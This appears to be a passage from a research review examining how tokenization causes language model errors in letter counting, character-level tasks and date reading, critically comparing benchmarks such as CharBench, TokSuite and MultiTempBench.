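Unusual segmentations lowered scores on most benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues then built four tasks in which they expected a different segmentation to help, and tested Llama on them. For three of the tasks they split the text into single characters, and for arithmetic they grouped the digits from the right.

| Task | Canonical tokens | Other segmentation | Share of errors recovered |
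|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | 21% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% | 15% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% | 46% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | 53% |

The letter-counting result bears directly on questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry". The test had 1,001 questions about how many times a word's most frequent letter occurs. Showing Llama each letter as its own token removed about a fifth of the errors, but it should have removed nearly all of them if hidden letters were the whole problem. Statistical studies of letter counting instead examine which words models miscount.

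This fifth could underestimate the tokenizer's contribution, because the new segmentation is unfamiliar to the model and can itself lower accuracy. Llama was trained on text in canonical tokens, and it lost about 20% of its score on average when ordinary benchmarks were split into single characters. If unfamiliarity had the same effect on letter counting, it would have reduced accuracy from 66.5% to about 53%, and making the letters visible would then have added 20 points rather than 7. The loss varied widely between benchmarks, so this calculation only illustrates how large the bias might be. Any error that remains after a change of segmentation is similarly hard to interpret, since it may be a computation error, or the new tokens may have removed one obstacle and added another.

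The gains may also overstate the tokenizer's part. Splitting a question into single characters makes it several times longer in tokens, which gives the model more computation before it answers. Singh and Strouse ruled out this explanation for addition, but Zheng and colleagues report no such control for letters. They also don't report how Llama did on the four tasks with random cuts, which would have shown whether these particular cuts were needed.

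Such controls would be especially useful for the code task. Choosing between four descriptions of a program doesn't obviously require knowing how its words are spelled, and Llama usually did much worse on multiple-choice questions in single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it may have had better access to the spelling of the code. Their results on CUTE, a benchmark that asks models to manipulate letters, words and sentences, are also hard to reconcile with a general benefit for spelling tasks. Llama's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7% with single characters, though losses on the word and sentence exercises may have hidden a gain on the letter exercises.

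The arithmetic result is the strongest of the four. Changing the segmentation corrected the largest share of errors in this experiment, the proposed mechanism predicts which sums should fail, and an earlier study with better controls supports the result. The input is also less unfamiliar, since three-digit tokens are common in training text and only their position changes. Researchers have proposed similar explanations for errors with dates, which a tokenizer may split at points that don't match the boundaries between year, month and day.

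### Other languages

Most of the 20 benchmarks were in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages, with six tasks and three models. They sampled at random from all possible segmentations of each question and reported the average drop relative to the canonical score.

| Model | Loss with random segmentation | Loss with single characters |
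|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice those that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model, though the benchmarks also differ. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. English makes up a large part of both the tokenizer's vocabulary and the training text, so models have had more opportunity to learn how English tokens are spelled. An estimate based on English may therefore understate how much models depend on their tokenizers in other languages.

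Splitting a question into more tokens makes it longer, and length alone could lower accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this on a set of science questions by keeping only random segmentations almost exactly as long as the canonical one. They conclude that the loss largely persists. For segmentations up to 5% longer, accuracy fell by about 2.8 points on average across the 24 languages they list. In English it hardly changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%, while in Hungarian it fell from 78.9% to 71.1%. So length can't be the only cause. But a segmentation of nearly the same length probably also keeps many of the original cuts, so it is hard to say how much of the larger losses is due to length.

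Training a model on many segmentations might remove the problem of unfamiliarity. Ghosh and Jyothi tried this with 1,116 English science questions, using up to 30 segmentations of each. In the most successful variant, average accuracy across the languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The gap was therefore 6.5 points before the training and 7.0 after it, although they describe the training as an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenization. Repeating the questions 30 times in canonical tokens produced most of the same improvement, so the model mainly got better at the task. Training on many more segmentations might still close the gap.

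In the same study, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, scored only 38.3% on the science questions with canonical tokens. Its score was about 28% higher with random ones, even though random cuts reveal nothing useful about a science question. Ghosh and Jyothi attribute the result to the model's frequent failure to follow instructions, including the instruction to answer with a single letter. Under the definition used here, the answers that random cuts corrected would count as segmentation errors, even though the canonical tokens had not hidden anything the model needed. A new segmentation can act like any other small disturbance to a prompt, and comparing a helpful segmentation with random ones can detect this.

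### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Another way to avoid unfamiliar input is to train a separate model for each tokenizer, so that every model is tested on the kind of tokens it learned from. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models of about one billion parameters on text in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models had the same architecture, the same source of training text and the same starting weights wherever their vocabularies overlapped. Their tokenizers came from existing models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, and ranged from ByT5's, which treats every byte as a token, to those with vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens.

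Altıntaş and colleagues began with questions easy enough for most of the models to answer, such as naming the capital of France. Native speakers then rewrote them with variations found in real text, including typing errors, missing accents, unusual characters and scientific notation. The full benchmark has about 5,000 questions. Unlike the experiments with Llama, this one changes the text of the questions, but all fourteen models receive the same changes. Differences between the models' results should therefore come from the tokenizers.

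On average, the models lost 24% of their accuracy on the variations. The loss ranged from 17% for TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with just 32,000 tokens, to 27% for Tekken, Mistral's tokenizer. ByT5, which processes every byte, lost 22%. The choice of tokenizer evidently matters, but because every model lost at least 17%, much of the loss must come from something they share, such as the difficulty of reading altered text after relatively little training.

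Decorative characters, such as letters inside circles, showed the effect of a single tokenizer feature most clearly. The models lost 53% of their accuracy on average when given these characters, but the model that used XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer converts them to ordinary letters before splitting the text into tokens. The other models therefore failed here largely because of how their tokenizers represented the text. However, a model with XGLM's tokenizer can't distinguish decorative characters from plain ones or produce them.

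Training larger models didn't make much difference. Three models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, lost 26%, 26% and 22%. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size. Seven billion parameters is small by current standards, but they also found only modest improvements in larger models that developers had trained for far longer.

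The comparison can't usually show which feature of a tokenizer is responsible, because the fourteen tokenizers differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, the method for choosing tokens and the treatment of spaces. They also compress text to different degrees, so the roughly 100 billion tokens used to train each model amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 for XGLM. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text and found similar patterns of robustness.

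The main limitation for studying these errors is the choice of questions. The benchmark includes only basic arithmetic, with no sums of ten-digit numbers, because the models were too small to do well at harder mathematics. The collection would suit a test with such sums, since five of the tokenizers split numbers into single digits and three split them into groups of up to three digits.

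## Letter-counting benchmarks and what predicts the errors

Even the largest models used to answer two instead of three when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens, not letters. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model must have learned that "raw" contains one r and "berry" contains two, and must then add them. It also has to learn the same spelling many times. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them.

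If tokenization causes letter-counting errors, words that the tokenizer splits differently should differ in difficulty, and letters should be harder to find in long tokens than in short ones. Giving Llama single-letter tokens removed about a fifth of its counting errors, but the model was not used to input in that form. Benchmarks with thousands of ordinary words can test these predictions without altering the tokens.

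### Two opposite findings from 2024

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words drawn at random from a list of a third of a million. Each model had to count how often each letter occurs in each word, and it failed a word if it got any count wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%.

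Fu and colleagues then measured how strongly different features of a word correlated with errors. The correlation was 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens, depending on the model, 0.40 to 0.59 for the number of letters, and 0.45 to 0.72 for the number of repeated letters. Word frequency made almost no difference. When a letter occurred exactly twice, models made about the same number of errors whether both copies were in one token or in two. They conclude that models can recognise letters but can't count them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

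A model could produce much the same pattern with a cruder strategy, by knowing which letters a word contains and always answering "one". It would be right about every letter that occurs once and wrong about every repeated letter, wherever the tokenizer splits the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models do roughly this. It tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions written so that the correct answers were evenly divided between one, two and three. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same answer every time, usually "one". Good results on letters that occur once are therefore weak evidence that a model can read letters well enough to count them.

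Zhang, Cao and You (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They used random strings made up of two different letters instead of words, so the models could not have memorised any spellings. GPT-4o mini counted the letters either immediately or while writing down a running count. The strings came in four formats, from plain text, where the tokenizer merges two to four letters into a token, to a list with every letter in quotation marks, where each letter is its own token. The table gives the accuracy in counting the letter a in strings of a's and b's.

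| Length of string | Running count | Plain string | Letters in quotation marks | Share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | no | 30.1% | 50.7% | 29% |
| 10–20 letters | yes | 45.7% | 96.8% | 94% |
| 20–30 letters | no | 15.1% | 15.8% | 1% |
| 20–30 letters | yes | 9.1% | 81.6% | 80% |
| 30–40 letters | no | 6.4% | 7.9% | 2% |
| 30–40 letters | yes | 2.0% | 56.1% | 55% |

For the longer strings, separating the letters barely helped unless the model also wrote down its count, and writing down the count lowered accuracy unless the letters were separated. Zhang and colleagues explain why both are necessary. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing a token. Writing the count down allows more steps, but each step helps only if the model can determine how many a's the next token contains. In the longest plain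 strings, all the wrong answers they analysed were too low, as expected if the model missed letters inside tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy depended less on the format. With a running count, it got 86.3% of the shortest plain strings right and 50.6% of the longest. It did best when commas and spaces separated the letters (94.9% and 91.4%) and slightly worse with quotation marks, perhaps because the extra tokens made its written reasoning too long.

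The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fu and colleagues told the models to reply directly, and under that condition Zhang and colleagues also found that separating letters helped little except in the shortest strings. Tokenization had a large effect only when the model had a workable way to count.

### What CharBench measures

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, reasonably object to experiments that insert separators. The extra characters add noise, lengthen the input and make it less like training text, so a change in accuracy may not come from the token boundaries. Singh and Strouse addressed this problem for addition by using separators that left the digit groups unchanged, but none of Zhang and colleagues' four formats does the same for letters. Length alone probably can't explain their results, though, since the same separators hardly helped with long strings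 when the model answered immediately.

CharBench leaves the words unchanged and looks for statistical patterns. Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings from MiniPile, a collection of training text, balanced across lengths of 4 to 10 characters. A program generated the questions and computed the answers, which makes scoring errors unlikely. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-7B and two Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The analysis requires public tokenizers, which all seven models have. The prompt asked for only the final number, so the models could not spell the word out first.

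| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first occurrence, counting from 0 | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last occurrence, counting from 0 | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The "strawberry" type of question is thus the easiest of the four. The 77.3% may overstate how well the models count, because most letters in a short word occur only once, so "one" is often the right answer. This may be why Mistral-7B beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama by ten points at counting a letter, even though Mistral's accuracy fell more steeply than any other model's as the true count rose.

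Uzan and Pinter scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then correlated these scores with properties of the word and its tokens. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases. The table shows the correlations averaged over the seven models.

| Property | Count a letter | First occurrence | Last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
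| Correct answer (the count or position) | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | not applicable | −0.23 | −0.15 |

On average, the true count is the best predictor of counting errors, followed by the length of the word, but both relations are weak. By squared correlation, the true count accounts for about 9% of the variation in errors, and the number of tokens accounts for almost none (0.2%).

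Tokenization matters more for finding a letter than for counting it. Accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, and for GPT-4o the length of that token was the strongest predictor in both letter-finding tasks, with a correlation of about −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last. This fits the usual explanation, because a model needs to know the order of the letters inside a token to locate one of them, but only how many times each letter appears to count them. Part of the effect may come from word length, since long tokens occur in long words. But word length had a correlation of only −0.14 for GPT-4o's answers about first occurrences, so it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

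### Why a weak correlation does not clear the tokenizer

The model receives every word in CharBench as tokens. The correlations therefore compare words split into two tokens with words split into three or four, but not with words whose letters the model receives directly. If every patient in a study smoked twenty cigarettes a day, smoking would not correlate with illness in that study, however harmful it was. Similarly, not receiving letters directly could cause most counting errors even if the number of tokens does not predict which words the model miscounts.

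Token count is also a poor measure of how much of a word's spelling is hidden from the model. If a ten-letter word is split into five tokens instead of two, each token hides fewer letters, which should make counting easier, but the model has more parts to add up. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer. These effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between token count and errors.

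*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters could count the characters in a string. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that were a single token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Splitting may have caused the drop, but the words with more tokens were presumably also longer. The benchmark also pairs English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. Across all tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference between words and random strings, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier, despite having more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer. Familiarity could also contribute, if models answer from memory about known words and go through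 unknown strings letter by letter.

Rabe and colleagues tested the effect of hidden spelling more directly by adding information about each token's spelling to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside a model. They left the tokens themselves unchanged. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with ordinary embeddings and one with the new ones. The new embeddings raised accuracy in counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, eliminating 17% of the errors, and accuracy in naming the letter at a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%, eliminating 7%. Missing information about spelling therefore caused some of the errors. But even the improved model usually failed, and neither model could reverse a single word. Models this small may be too weak to use the spelling information they receive.

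Larger models encode a good deal of information about spelling without such help. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The probes identified a word's first, last and most frequent letter more accurately than chance or simple cues would allow, even when the word appeared in a sentence that contained no question about spelling. About 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings.

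It is harder to tell whether the models also represent letter counts. Datta and colleagues report that probes recovered the right count from most layers with over 80% accuracy, even when the model answered wrongly, and that the last layers pushed the answer towards a default such as "one". If the models do represent the counts, many of their wrong answers are computation errors. But a probe can partly guess a count from the length of the word, since longer words repeat more letters. Acharya and colleagues found that their own counting probes did no better than such cues until they chose words for which the cues were useless. Datta and colleagues kept the training and test words separate, which prevents memorisation but doesn't stop a probe from using these cues.

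### Practical tasks and the cost of spelling things out

People rarely need a chatbot to count letters, but they do ask models to read tables, maps and codes in which single characters matter. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark of ten such tasks. Among other things, models must convert DNA sequences, mask credit card numbers, align table columns, find objects on a text map and decide who has won a game of Gomoku (five in a row). The tasks require little reasoning beyond reading and tracking characters.

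| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps from the game Sokoban | 48% | 98% | 29% | 11% |
| Maps from the game FrozenLake | 59% | 99% | 33% | 18% |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 34% | 94% | 30% | 16% |
| Biological sequences | 32% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5, a reasoning model, got nearly everything in these four tasks right. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 improved on its non-reasoning counterpart V3 in a similar way, by splitting the tokens into characters in its written reasoning. This takes a lot of text. On Gomoku, GPT-5 used about 11,600 tokens per question, compared with about 470 for GPT-4. OpenAI's o4-mini got 42% of the diagonal Gomoku questions right with a low reasoning setting and 97% with a high one.

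Hou and colleagues sort the failures into two classes. In tokenization-induced errors, the model misreads characters that share a token, as when DeepSeek-V3 misread a Gomoku board because several positions were in one token. In overthinking, the model reasons at length without making progress. R1, for example, used more than 12,000 tokens repeatedly reconsidering how to split a simple row of the board. Hou and colleagues identified both classes by reading the models' answers, without changing the segmentation. Segmentation therefore likely caused the errors in the first class, but nobody has shown that different tokens would correct them.

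The small DeepSeek model in the last column is a reasoning model, yet it did worse than the ordinary Qwen model that Hou and colleagues treat as its base. They suggest that it can't keep track of characters reliably, so longer reasoning adds mistakes instead of removing them. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a model that reads each character correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of reading 100 characters without a mistake, compared with 90% for a model that is correct 99.9% of the time. Spelling things out therefore helps only if a model makes very few mistakes per step. In the 32-billion-parameter versions, the reasoning model did much better than the ordinary one on both kinds of map, but still did worse on Gomoku.

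Hou and colleagues also made the small reasoning model reason about biological sequences for a fixed number of tokens. Its answers improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse. The decline may be partly artificial, because the experimenters inserted words such as "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise have stopped.

Long reasoning can cause errors even when a model counts the r's in "strawberry". In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the final answer changed from 3 to 6 and then to 8 as the reasoning grew longer. Six was the number of r's in the entire reasoning, and eight was the number in a recent stretch of it. When the experimenters forced the answer to match the count for the word itself, it returned to 3. These are computation errors, because the model spelled the word correctly but then counted the r's in the wrong text.

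### Current models and remembered words

With written reasoning switched on, the 2025 and 2026 models in SyntaxBench gave the correct length of every single-token English word and of 75% of words with six or more tokens. Reasoning did not always help, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without it and 88.6% with it when given four worked examples of how to recognise palindromes. The hardest task was to copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words, which the best model did correctly 6.75% of the time. SyntaxBench includes no closed models and none above 32 billion parameters, so its results probably understate what the strongest models can do.

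The evidence on letter counting in recent AI products is mostly anecdotal. On 28 April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT account on X announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026), a user replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry". When TechRadar tested GPT-5.5, it correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but found only two in "cranberry", which also has three. In June, Kobe Yank-Jacobs reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026) that Google's AI search summaries still found p's in the word "Google".

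Such results suggest that models often remember the answer for "strawberry" instead of working it out. Rabe and colleagues reached a similar view after trying ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini in November 2025. The models answered the direct question correctly but failed on slight variations. In January 2026 the researchers collected more screenshots, which they regard as evidence of explicit training on the question. Memory is a plausible explanation because the answer has appeared in many articles and even in research prompts, such as the one in which Fu and colleagues used the letter counts for "strawberry" as their worked example.

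Misspelled variants are harder to interpret. In the forum thread *How many rs in strawberrry*, users asked Google's Gemini 2.0 models to count the r's in "strawberrry", which has four, and several models answered three. They might have remembered the famous answer, or they might have treated the extra letter as a typing error and counted the r's in the intended word. One of the models restored the normal spelling in its reply. "Cranberry" is a better test because it is an ordinary word with the same number of r's as "strawberry", although one or two attempts per model can't show how often the error occurs. Random samples of ordinary words, as in CharBench, avoid both problems.

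## Dates, split tokens and the order of day and month

Language models can misread dates for two separate reasons. A tokenizer may split a date at places that don't match its year, month and day, so that one token holds the end of the day and the start of the year. These splits can cause segmentation errors. The order of day and month can also be ambiguous, even when each component has its own token. For example, 03/07/2023 means 3 July in Britain and March 7 in the United States. Mixing up the day and the month is a convention error.

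Writing the month as a word removes the ambiguity but also changes the tokens, so a better score in that format doesn't show which change helped.

### How tokenizers cut a date

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared how tokenizers split 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 written month first. They gave each split a fragmentation ratio, which measures how far the tokens depart from the date's components.

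| Tokenizer | Tokens | Fragmentation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10, 27, 1606 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 | 0.40 |
| Qwen | 1, 0, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0, 6 | 0.55 |

The ratio starts at 0 and adds up four penalties:

- 0.10 if the tokenizer breaks up the year, month or day
- 0.10 if it loses a separator, such as a slash
- 0.05 for each token beyond the ideal number
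- 0.30 times the distance between the actual and ideal tokens, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have none in common

Llama 3 produces three tokens, the ideal number, but none of them is an ideal token, so its ratio is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The formula gives 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.65 for Qwen's eight tokens. The published value is 0.55, which equals the total without the 0.10 penalty for breaking up components.

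The ratio rates Qwen's tokens as worse than Llama's, which is questionable because Llama's token 716 combines the last digit of the day with the first two digits of the year, while Qwen's one-digit tokens never mix components. One-digit tokens also worked best for learning arithmetic in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously evaluated the ratio.

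### Accuracy on unusual dates

*Date Fragments* includes a benchmark of 6,500 questions about dated events, whether two strings are the same date, and adding or subtracting days. Fragmentation and accuracy had a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four historical periods. Bhatia and colleagues associate heavy fragmentation with losses of up to ten points on historical and future dates. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 61.7% on dates before 2000.

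Older dates are also rarer in training text, and models have less information about what happened on them. Llama 3's tokenizer fragments dates before 2000 only slightly more than recent ones (0.29 against 0.27), yet Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was five points lower on the older dates. For that model at least, something other than fragmentation probably caused most of that gap.

The published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-4o mini scores at least 58.2% in every period in the table by period, but 53.2% overall in another table, though the captions describe the same task. A third table breaks accuracy down by date format, and its figures for Qwen on the three formats without separators (46.50, 50.25 and 51.98) exactly match a smaller Qwen model's figures for three of the periods. The correlation of −0.42 between fragmentation and accuracy across formats is therefore hard to trust.

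If the remaining format figures are right, separators help. OpenAI's model scored 61.2% on dates such as 27101606 and 71.2% on dates such as 27/10/1606, so adding slashes removed about 26% of the errors. But slashes also show that the string is a date. In an earlier benchmark, *DateLogicQA*, Bhatia, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked models for the time 7 years and 9 months after 10271446. GPT-4 Turbo treated the number as a Unix timestamp, a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and two other models returned another eight-digit number. These look more like convention errors than segmentation errors.

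DateLogicQA has 190 questions in seven date formats. Four of its authors graded the answers of 12 models by hand, noting separately whether each model had misread the date or reasoned badly about it. The models did best with dates such as "1616, April 23" (57% correct) and worst with dates such as 1616/113 (31%), where 113 is the day of the year. Bhatia and colleagues attribute misread dates to tokenization, but the graders saw only the answers, which can't show why a model misread a date. The 1616/113 format also requires a calculation that the other formats don't, because the model has to convert the day number into a month and day.

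### How models put a date back together

A model that receives a date in pieces can still reconstruct it. To find the layer where this happens, Bhatia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats and trained a probe at each layer to tell whether the two dates were the same. They treated the first layer whose probe reached 80% accuracy as the point where the model had compensated for the fragmentation.

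| Model | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | layer 12 | never |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | layer 15 | layer 16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 8 | layer 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 4 | layer 17 |

For the older dates, the two larger models reached this point much earlier than the two smaller ones, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed only 4 of its 28 layers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models repair fragmented dates sooner.

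Recent dates took longer, which is odd because they are more familiar and models do better on them. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer splits the prefix "20" unevenly, but Qwen's tokenizer always splits it into 2 and 0. The choice of dates offers a simpler explanation. Two random dates between 1600 and 2010 almost always have different years, often in different centuries, so a probe can tell them apart by the year alone. Two dates between 2010 and 2025 always share the first two digits of the year and sometimes the whole year. The results for dates from 2025 to 2599, another wide range, exactly matched those for 1600 to 2010. The results in the early layers may therefore show that some comparisons are easy, not that the model has already reconstructed the full date.

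In a second experiment, the reconstruction appeared much later. Llama 3 judged whether 03122025, split into the tokens 031, 220 and 25, was a valid date. Bhatia and colleagues traced how the tokens contributed to the answer and found them becoming active at layers 26 and 27, in the order 25, 220, 031. They contrast this with a human reader, who would see 03 as March and 12 as the day, though a British reader would see 3 December. The order of the tokens is tentative because the method scores possible paths using a formula that the researchers had not validated.

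### Dates with only one reading

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tests models on dates in many untidy formats, but removes the ambiguity by always writing the month as a word and the year with four digits. One task is to convert strings such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" to the international standard format, which starts with the year (7111-02-26). GPT-5 got between 89% and 98% right, depending on the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, got about 4% right when simply asked and 54% when it had worked examples and reasoned in writing.

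After fine-tuning, small Qwen2.5 models reached perfect accuracy on new dates, both at converting them and at adding 250 days. Qwen's tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits, has one of the highest fragmentation ratios in *Date Fragments*, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. A model can therefore learn to handle dates split into single digits, though the splitting may increase the training it needs.

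A model can read a date correctly and still miscalculate because of calendar rules. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests cases such as the night clocks go forward, when the minute after 1:59 is 3:00. The benchmark requires answers in a fixed format and scores format and correctness separately. When the prompt explained the format, Microsoft's Phi-4 formatted 97.8% of its answers correctly, up from 74.6%, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, formatted every answer correctly on 1,000 generated questions but still got 23% of them wrong. The models could write at most 128 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

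### Five languages and three calendars

*Date Fragments* covers only English-style dates. Its follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, March 2026), adds German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language. To build the benchmark, MultiTempBench, the researchers translated 750 English questions into the other four languages and wrote the dates in each question in four formats, producing 15,000 questions. Some formats use the Islamic or the Chinese lunar calendar. The questions cover date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, and 20 models had to answer them directly, without written reasoning.

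The new fragmentation ratio has the same four parts with different weights. It adds 0.2 if the tokenizer breaks up a component, 0.2 if it loses a separator, 0.1 for each extra token and 0.5 times the distance from the ideal tokens. The researchers derived these weights from five graduate students' ratings of how badly fragmented 100 tokenized dates were. The ratio therefore predicts how fragmented a date looks to people, which may differ from how much trouble it gives a model.

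The researchers also measured how well each model orders time internally by training a linear probe to read the year from its hidden states. The probe does well if the model represents successive years in order along a roughly straight line, which could make it easier for the model to move forward or backward in time. The table shows how both measures correlate with accuracy across models.

| Language | Web text available | Fragmentation, date arithmetic | Fragmentation, time zones | Internal ordering, all tasks |
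|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.77 |
| German | 66 GB | weak | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | weak | −0.13 | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | −0.89 | −0.54 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | −0.97 | −0.74 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 answers, from 19 models on all 15,000 questions, gave similar results. It estimated the effect of each measure while controlling for question difficulty and model ability. For Arabic and Hausa, the coefficient for fragmentation was −0.126 per standard deviation, so more fragmented dates were associated with more errors. For English, German and Chinese, it was close to zero (0.009), while the coefficient for internal ordering was 0.087. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that tokenization is the main bottleneck in languages with little training text and that the internal representation of time matters more in the others. They suggest that fragmented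 dates appear often enough in English, German and Chinese for models to learn to reassemble them.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. When a language has little text on the web, a tokenizer has few chances to learn useful merges for it, and a model has little training in understanding questions written in it. Scarce data could therefore cause both the fragmentation and the errors. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that two languages are too few to represent all languages with little data. Grouping Arabic with Hausa is also questionable, because Arabic has more than half as much web text as Chinese and over 90 times as much as Hausa.

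The fragmentation figures don't explain why models do so badly in Hausa. All 14 tokenizers in the study have lower average fragmentation ratios for Hausa dates than for English dates in the ordinary calendar. GPT-4's ratio is 0.12 for Hausa and 0.23 for English. Fragmentation could still do more harm in Hausa if models have had less training in reassembling its dates, but then the lack of training would matter at least as much as the tokenizer.

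The published accuracies, which average the three tasks, also follow fragmentation less closely than a correlation of −0.97 suggests. Gemma 3 4B has one of the highest ratios for Hausa dates (0.33) but the second-best accuracy in Hausa (46.3%), while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has one of the lowest ratios (0.13) and an accuracy of 2.0%. Some models may have failed for reasons unrelated to dates. Qwen 3 14B averaged 16.8% across the languages, far below the 41.5% of the smaller Qwen 3 4B.

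The regression is also less precise than 285,000 answers would suggest. Each model has one measure of internal ordering per language, so the measure takes at most 95 different values.

The benchmark allows a better test because one of its four formats, 2023-07-03, is the same string in English, German, Chinese and Hausa. If accuracy in Hausa is just as low in this format, the way the tokenizer splits the date can't be the reason. But Bhatia and colleagues don't report results by format, and they didn't test the models on the same Hausa dates split into different tokens, as Zheng and colleagues did with sums.

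### Whether ambiguity lowered GPT-4o's English score

GPT-4o scored 54.3% on the English questions in MultiTempBench and 70.0% on the German ones, although it was trained on far more English text. Ambiguous dates could contribute to this difference. In one of the English formats, 03/07/2023 means 3 July, but the prompt (the question and a request for the final answer) doesn't state that the day comes first. The German version is 03.07.2023, and both the language and the periods suggest that order.

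By a rough calculation, confusing day and month could explain at most about 9 points of the 15.7-point gap. Swapping them changes a date's meaning only if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 days in a year, or 36%. Only a quarter of the English questions use the ambiguous format. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, about 9% of the English questions could be misread in this way, and GPT-4o would lose about 9 points if it got all of these wrong for that reason alone.

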